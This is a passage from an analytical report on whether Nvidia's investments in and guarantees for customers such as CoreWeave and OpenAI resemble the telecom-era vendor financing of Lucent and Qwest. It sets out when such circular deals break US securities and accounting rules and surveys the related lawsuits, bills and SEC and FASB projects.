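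A secret side agreement can turn an ordinary sale into a false one, because the company records a contract that differs from the real deal. Qwest could not properly record its sale to Cable & Wireless in full before delivering the capacity that Cable & Wireless eventually wanted, even though Cable & Wireless might well have used it.

### Nvidia's sales under the same test

Customers do appear to be using Nvidia's chips. Nvidia was still short of supply in July. Its own payments were only about 3% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so other customers paid for nearly all the computing power CoreWeave sold. One of those customers is OpenAI, which Nvidia also funds, and this weakens the CoreWeave evidence. But OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. It needs computing power to run ChatGPT, whereas Homestore's suppliers had little need for advertising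 on AOL.

A better test will be how much Nvidia has to pay for unsold capacity under its $36 billion of AI cloud agreements. A sharp rise in these payments would suggest that the cloud companies had bought more chips than they could use.

Many of Nvidia's customers can pay with their own money. The largest cloud and consumer internet companies bought about half of what Nvidia sold in the six months to July. Among the companies Nvidia funds, OpenAI raised $80 billion from Amazon and SoftBank in addition to Nvidia's $30 billion, and Anthropic can now sell shares to the public. But OpenAI needed Nvidia's guarantee to lease the Ohio data centre site on the agreed terms, so Nvidia's sales there will depend on its own support, much as Lucent's sales to Winstar did.

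Outside funding is only partly reassuring, because many customers can lose it at once. Lucent's filing for 2001 lists "reduced access to capital" among its customers' problems. OpenAI's and CoreWeave's ability to raise money in 2026 is good evidence that they could pay for chips that year, but much weaker evidence that they will be able to pay in 2028.

Nobody has published evidence of a secret side agreement in Nvidia's chip sales. The control failures Nvidia admitted in December concerned executives' relationships, not sales contracts. But Qwest's executives hid their promises from the outside auditor, so a clean audit opinion would not rule out a side agreement at Nvidia. The SEC's inquiry into Nvidia's accounting is still open.

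Global Crossing told its shareholders both what it received from the carriers in its swaps and what it had committed to pay them, though it left one large deal out of the second-quarter totals. Nvidia discloses less on this point, because it publishes what it invests but not what the companies it funds buy from it. The comparison is a little unfair to Nvidia, because Global Crossing's adjusted earnings would have been almost zero without the swaps, while Nvidia would probably keep most of its sales without its investments.

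### How far the parallel with Lucent holds

On the published evidence, Nvidia's sales look much more like Lucent's than like Qwest's or Homestore's. Cisco, which Michael Burry compared with Nvidia, was a smaller lender than Lucent. By spring 2001 it had offered customers $1.1 billion in financing that year, mostly as leases, according to eWeek.

Nvidia has promised its customers more support than Lucent did, relative to its size. Its guarantees, cloud agreements and leases for other companies total $164.5 billion, or 54% of its revenue of about $303 billion in the year to July 2026, compared with Lucent's peak of 28%. Without the Ohio guarantees, which have not yet taken effect, Nvidia's figure is about 20%. Neither of Nvidia's percentages includes the shares it has bought in its customers.

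Unlike Nvidia, Lucent mostly promised loans, which a struggling carrier had to repay on schedule. Nvidia's investments in shares don't have to be repaid, so they are less likely to push a customer into bankruptcy. If a customer did go bankrupt, though, Nvidia would be among the last to be paid.

The best argument against comparing Nvidia with the telecom vendors is its cash flow. Lucent's operations used up cash even in the boom years of 1999 and 2000, while Nvidia's brought in $74.4 billion in the six months to July. Some of that money came from customers Nvidia had funded. But even if all $35.2 billion of its net purchases of other companies' shares had come back as chip orders, its operations would still have brought in $39.2 billion from elsewhere. A similar subtraction turned Global Crossing's operating cash flow negative.

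Nvidia is also in a stronger position with its customers than Lucent was. Lucent was late to market with an important optical product, and competitive pricing helped cut its gross margin from 48% to 40.5% in fiscal 2000. It lent to customers partly to win orders that might have gone to Nortel or another supplier. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, and it has had more orders than it can fill.

A slump could still hurt Nvidia badly even if few of its guarantees failed. In fiscal 2001 Lucent set aside the equivalent of 8% of the previous year's revenue for bad debts and customer loans. For Nvidia, the same proportion would be about $24 billion, or two months of operating cash at the recent pace. Lucent's revenue also fell by 26%. A similar fall would cost Nvidia about $80 billion in sales and, at its current margin, $60 billion in gross profit. Lucent then had to pay $508 million to settle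 commitments to its own suppliers. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers, some of which it can cancel, total $279 billion.

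## When a circular deal breaks securities law

US law allows a supplier to invest in its customers, lend to them or guarantee their rent. Lucent's loans to weak phone companies were legal. A circular deal breaks securities law when the supplier's accounts or public statements mislead investors about it. Some rules require accurate reports whatever the company intended, while others punish deliberate or reckless deception.

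### Accurate reports and records

Section 13 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies with publicly traded shares to file the reports the SEC prescribes, and courts have interpreted this to mean that the reports must be true. Companies must also keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, and maintain adequate accounting controls. Individuals who knowingly falsify the books or bypass the controls are themselves breaking the law.

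A company can breach its duties under section 13 by accident. If a salesperson hides a side letter from the accountants, the company files an inaccurate report even if nobody at head office knew. The SEC can then order the company to stop violating section 13 and may seek a fine, but investors generally cannot sue under that section.

A material weakness in controls isn't automatically a violation. In 2019 the SEC settled with four companies that had reported such weaknesses for at least seven consecutive years without fixing them. Nvidia disclosed its weaknesses within weeks of the start of the board's investigation, which helps its position. The SEC will probably care more about how long Nvidia's executives had been ignoring the conflict-of-interest policy.

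Rule 12b-20 requires a company to add any material information needed to keep the rest of the report from misleading readers. A company can therefore fill in every item on the form and still break the rule. Suppose the supplier in the $10 billion example explained its growth by citing "strong demand from cloud companies". That would be true but would leave out that the supplier had funded the orders itself.

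Nvidia has a partial defence to this kind of complaint because it mentioned in its 10-K that some of the companies it funds buy its products. The defence has been weaker since July, when Nvidia dropped that mention.

### The elements of fraud

Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. It bans fraudulent schemes, untrue statements of material fact and misleading omissions in connection with buying or selling securities. An investor who sues under it must prove:

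- a false statement or misleading omission about something material;
- intent to deceive, or recklessness, which lawyers call scienter;
- a connection with a purchase or sale of securities;
- reliance on the deception;
- a financial loss;
- that the deception caused the loss.

The SEC doesn't have to prove the last three. Investors in large listed companies rarely have to show that they read the false statement, because courts presume that the share price reflected the statement and that investors relied on the price.

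Causation is harder to prove. Suppose an investor buys a share for $200, of which $10 is due to false accounts. The truth comes out during a market slump and the price falls to $150. The investor can recover about $10, because the slump caused the rest of the loss.

The main obstacle in a case about circular deals is proving scienter, which means intent to deceive or recklessness. Since 1995, investors have had to set out facts that strongly suggest scienter before they can demand a company's internal documents. Optimism alone is not fraud, and a manager who invests in a struggling cloud company may sincerely expect it to succeed.

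### Silence and half-truths

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil, much of it high in sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule that would bar most ships from burning such oil from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its reports. In 2018 it announced a fall in storage contracts, and its shares lost about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers false statements and misleading omissions. It argued that Item 303, the SEC's rule on describing known trends, required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

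In April 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Moab, holding that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not "pure omissions". Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* explains a pure omission as silence that carries no particular meaning. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't mention it has made a pure omission, while one who says only that he had dessert has told a half-truth.

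Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab*, investors can still sue if a company's violation of Item 303 makes something it did say misleading. Powell (2024), in *Pure omissions cannot support private securities fraud claims without misleading statements*, adds that the SEC can still enforce Item 303. The Court did not decide whether the parts of Rule 10b-5 that ban fraudulent schemes could cover silence.

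If Item 303 did require Nvidia to publish how much of its revenue comes from companies it has funded, the SEC could bring a case under section 13 over the omission. Investors, however, would have to find a statement that the omission made misleading. One candidate is Nvidia's claim in November 2025 that it does not engage in vendor financing. Nvidia could reply that the market already knew about its investments in customers and its guarantee, and this would probably succeed because investors can't easily claim that a company misled them about facts it had published.

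Warnings can also be half-truths. Federal appeals judges in California, where Nvidia is based, have allowed suits against companies that described a risk as a possibility when it had already happened. If Nvidia warned that customers it supports might run into financial trouble when it knew one had already stopped paying rent, the warning could be the basis of a fraud claim.

The Court contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the documents a company uses to sell new securities. Investors can sue under section 11 if those documents omit a required fact, without proving that the company intended to deceive them. If Nvidia used such documents to sell its $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, the bondholders can sue more easily than its shareholders. They would recover little, though, because the bonds of a company this strong have not lost much value.

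### Charter's suppliers and who can sue them

Charter Communications, the cable company, bought set-top boxes from Scientific-Atlanta and Motorola. In 2000, when it was about to miss its targets, it agreed to pay them $20 extra for each box, and they returned the extra money by buying advertising from Charter. Charter spread the cost of the boxes over several years but counted the advertising as revenue at once. Its investors alleged that the arrangement let it book $17 million of false revenue, according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rebuffs Attempt to Impose "Scheme" Liability on Secondary Actors*.

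The investors sued the two suppliers, and in 2008 the Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta*. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Further Restricts Private Securities Claims Alleging Deceptive Conduct* (2008) reports that the justices voted 5–3 to uphold the lower court's result, but for different reasons. Their main reason was that the investors could not have relied on anything the suppliers did, because the suppliers had told the public nothing about the deals. The investors had relied on Charter's accounts, and Charter had decided what to put in them.

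The SEC can still pursue business partners. Congress gave it the power to charge anyone who knowingly helps another person commit securities fraud, and in 2010 extended that power to cover people who help recklessly. The SEC had already settled with both of Charter's suppliers over similar deals with another cable company, Adelphia.

For Nvidia, *Stoneridge* is mostly a protection. If CoreWeave misreported a deal with Nvidia, CoreWeave's shareholders could not sue Nvidia merely for being the other party. Nor could Nvidia's shareholders sue OpenAI merely because Nvidia had wrongly accounted for a deal between the two companies. The protection does not cover a company's own public statements, such as the press release in which Nvidia and OpenAI announced their 2025 plan. Nvidia's shareholders can also still sue Nvidia over its own accounts.

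### Five versions of the $10 billion deal

In each version below, the supplier pays $10 billion for a 10% stake in the cloud company, which spends the money on the supplier's chips. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make. The supplier reports $10 billion of revenue, and the sums are material.

| Version of the deal | Revenue the rules allow ($ billion) | Profit on the sale ($ billion) | Legal result |
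|---|---|---|---|
| Fair price, with the investment and sales disclosed | 10 | 7.5 | Lawful |
| Fair price, with the link between them left out | 10 | 7.5 | Usually lawful, but open to an SEC case |
| Secret promise to buy the chips back for $10 billion | 0 | 0 | Fraud |
| Shares worth only $7 billion | 7 | 4.5 | Misreported, and fraud if managers knew |
| Finance chief secretly owns 60% of the cloud company | 10 | 7.5 | Misreported, and fraud by the finance chief |

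Suppose the supplier promises to buy the chips back after two years for the full $10 billion if the cloud company wants to return them. The chips will be worth far less by then, so the cloud company will almost certainly return them. ASC 606 treats this as a loan, so the supplier must record the $10 billion as debt and keep the chips on its own balance sheet. If the buy-back price were $4 billion and the cloud company still seemed likely to return the chips, the deal would be a lease, and the supplier would record the other $6 billion as revenue over the two years.

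Either promise is lawful if the accountants know about it and account for it correctly. If they know about it but account for it incorrectly, the supplier has misreported its revenue. Hiding the promise from them is fraud, as happened when Qwest's executives did so. Nvidia's planned support for the resale value of chips is a milder promise, because the customer would keep the chips and Nvidia would only make up a shortfall in the resale price. Nvidia could therefore normally still record a sale, less the value of the promise.

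The supplier could defend paying $10 billion for the shares if that price fell within the range of honest estimates. It would be in serious trouble if its own analysts had valued the shares at $7 billion and a manager had written that the extra $3 billion would secure the chip order. At a well-advised company, a circular deal is most likely to become a fraud case because of documents like these, since neither the price nor the sale looks wrong on its own.

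**The undisclosed related party.** The revenue is correct, but the supplier has left out a required note, so it has broken section 13 even if the finance chief deceived everyone else at the company. Whether the supplier also committed fraud depends on whether a court attributes the finance chief's knowledge to it. Courts usually attribute a senior executive's knowledge to the company, but they may make an exception for one who acted purely against its interests. If investigators found that Megaspeed was a related party, Nvidia would be in a similar position. The dispute would then be about what Nvidia's executives knew, including whether they realised they had to report the relationship.

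### The lawsuits against Nvidia

Investors began suing within days of the board opening its investigation. One early complaint challenges Nvidia's statements about the diversion of chips to China and Jensen Huang's description of the company's dealings with Megaspeed as "normal", according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Investor Lawsuit Over Jensen Huang Disclosure Claims* (2026). The challenge to "normal" is a half-truth claim. A court might dismiss the word as too vague to deceive anyone, but it is harder to defend if the speaker had a private relationship with one of the customer's executives.

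A proposed class action covers people who bought Nvidia securities between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026. Levine (2026), in *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*, notes that no court has yet certified the class. Investors have until 8 January 2027 to apply to lead the case, according to *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Securities Class Action* (2026), a page on which the law firm Hagens Berman seeks clients.

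The plaintiffs should find it easy to prove what Huang knew about his own relationship, but causation will be much harder to prove because Nvidia's shares were reacting to several pieces of bad news at once. The sharp falls on 20 November and on the day of the late-filing notice also came after the proposed period ended, so the plaintiffs will probably try to extend it.

Other shareholders are suing on Nvidia's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026) describes one such suit, which Steve Schnipper filed on 18 November against Huang, Colette Kress and current and former directors. The complaint alleges under section 14(a) of the Exchange Act that Nvidia's proxy statements were misleading. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* reports claims that directors and executives made $2 billion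 from insider trades while ignoring warnings.

These complaints centre on Megaspeed and Huang's conduct, not on Nvidia's stakes in its customers. A suit about the stakes would need a hidden fact and a fall in the share price when that fact came out. So far, most of the worrying facts about OpenAI and CoreWeave have come from the companies' own announcements.

### Letters and bills in Congress

In a letter to Huang on 2 December 2026, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren questioned whether Nvidia misled financial regulators or tax authorities about sales billed to Singapore (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Those sales came to more than $23 billion in fiscal 2025, or 18% of revenue. Wyden and Warren will chair the Senate's finance and banking committees from January.

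The senators also put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025, more than twice the estimates based on customs records. At a 75% margin, Nvidia's gross profit on $12 billion would be $9 billion. If half of that fell in fiscal 2025, it would exceed 5% of the roughly $73 billion Nvidia earned that year, a rule of thumb for materiality. That would weaken any argument that the sums were too small to matter, even without considering Huang's relationship.

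Dayen (2026), in *Will Democrats Broaden the Nvidia Probe?*, complained that Huang's closed-door testimony to Congress had not focused on Nvidia's business model and urged Democrats to focus on it at the public hearing.

The AUDIT AI Act, a bill introduced on 19 November, addresses circular deals more directly. Faisal (2026), in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*, reports that its sponsors are two Democrats and two Republicans, all on the banking committee. The bill would give the SEC 180 days to write new disclosure rules. Non-financial companies would have to identify the entities and arrangements that finance their AI infrastructure, including leases and guarantees, in annual and quarterly reports. The SEC could also require them to disclose ownership stakes, debt levels and major counterparties, according to *US senators seek greater disclosure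 of AI financing risks* (IANS, 2026).

Under the bill, Nvidia would probably have to name the financing vehicles it now reports only as a total. But the bill is aimed at infrastructure, so an ordinary purchase of shares in a model maker might fall outside it. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it, because bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

### What the SEC and FASB are doing

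SEC officials have so far relied on existing rules. David Woodcock, the head of enforcement, told Reuters in October 2026 that "our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information". According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), Reuters presented worries about circular deals as background to the interview but did not link any particular deal to the SEC's scrutiny. In December 2025, the SEC's investor advisers had recommended new AI disclosures, but these concerned board oversight and the effects of using AI, not financing.

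In May 2026 Sheri York, an SEC deputy chief accountant, said that investors benefit when they understand how a data-centre transaction "ties together" (Iacone, 2026, *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing*). Current rules don't require companies to explain this. One arrangement can fall under the standards on leases, guarantees, revenue and investments, and a company can follow each of them without explaining how the parts fit together.

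The SEC has proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to Forvis Mazars' *Quarterly Financial Reporting Update Q2 2026* (2026). Nvidia's stakes in other companies doubled in value in the quarter to April 2026. Under half-yearly reporting, shareholders would have waited until August to learn the new total.

FASB is slowly starting to examine the subject. Deloitte's *FASB Releases IAC Meeting Recap* (2026) lists the "circular nature" of AI transactions among the topics the board's investor advisers discussed in November 2025. CFO Dive reported that in April 2026 FASB's chair added a research project on data-centre investments and their financing. The project is an early step, but it may lead to changes in the standards.

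Two narrower FASB projects are further along. One concerns payments to a customer's own customers, which is how Nvidia's money reaches Anthropic when Anthropic rents from Microsoft. According to Deloitte's *Summary of the June Meeting of the Emerging Issues Task Force* (2026), FASB's advisory group recommended applying the revenue-reduction test if the seller promised its customer, even implicitly, to make the payment. The test would also apply if the payment amounted to a price cut that the customer could reasonably expect its own customer to receive. FASB accepted the recommendation in August and told its staff to draft a proposal, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds August 19 Meeting* (2026).

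Microsoft invested in Anthropic alongside Nvidia, so it must have expected Nvidia's payment. Showing that the payment was a price cut for Microsoft would be harder. Even if that were shown, Nvidia would deduct only the amount it overpaid, because the advisory group did not change that part of the test.

The other project could affect who counts as a related party. FASB decided to drop the presumption that an investor with less than 20% of the votes lacks significant influence, according to Accounting Today's *FASB adds projects on private credit, contractual sale restrictions, taxes*. *FASB Focuses on Equity Method Investments in Latest Proposal* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in late October that the board had published the proposal. The comment period is 75 days, so responses are due around January 2027.

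Under the proposal, Nvidia could no longer start by assuming that its small share of CoreWeave's votes gives it no influence. It would have to weigh the other signs of influence, though it could still reach the same conclusion. The proposal would also apply the significant-influence test to every type of entity, including partnerships, which now face a much lower threshold. Some of Nvidia's fund investments might therefore stop being related parties.

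### Should the SEC or FASB require more?

A rule aimed at circular deals would make a supplier publish, in one place, the money it has put into its customers and its sales to them. The main argument for it is that current rules mostly depend on whether the supplier can influence the customer, but a supplier with only 3% of the votes can still finance every chip a customer buys, and investors want to know whether the supplier's money is paying for the orders.

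Such a rule would also make fraud easier to punish. After *Macquarie*, a company that says nothing about its funded sales is mostly safe from private suits. If it had to publish a figure and published a false one, investors could sue over the untrue statement under Rule 10b-5, provided they could prove scienter and the other elements.

Opponents can cite Marsha Hunt, a FASB board member, who warned during a discussion of private credit that new disclosure requirements cost companies money even where the items are immaterial. That cost is a good reason to set a high threshold, such as $1 billion of support for customers, but not to exempt Nvidia, which already estimates what its indirect customers buy.

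Commercial secrecy is a more serious objection. If a supplier disclosed its sales to a single neocloud, competitors could estimate that customer's expansion plans and perhaps the price it paid. The supplier could avoid most of this risk by publishing one total for all the customers it has funded.

Companies could also design deals to avoid the rule. A supplier could invest in an independent fund that bought the chips and leased them to the customer, without investing directly in the customer. A rule limited to direct share purchases would not have covered Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI. To cover these deals, the rule would have to include guarantees, promises to rent capacity and stakes in financing vehicles. It would then be longer and more expensive to follow, and companies would have more room to argue about what counts.
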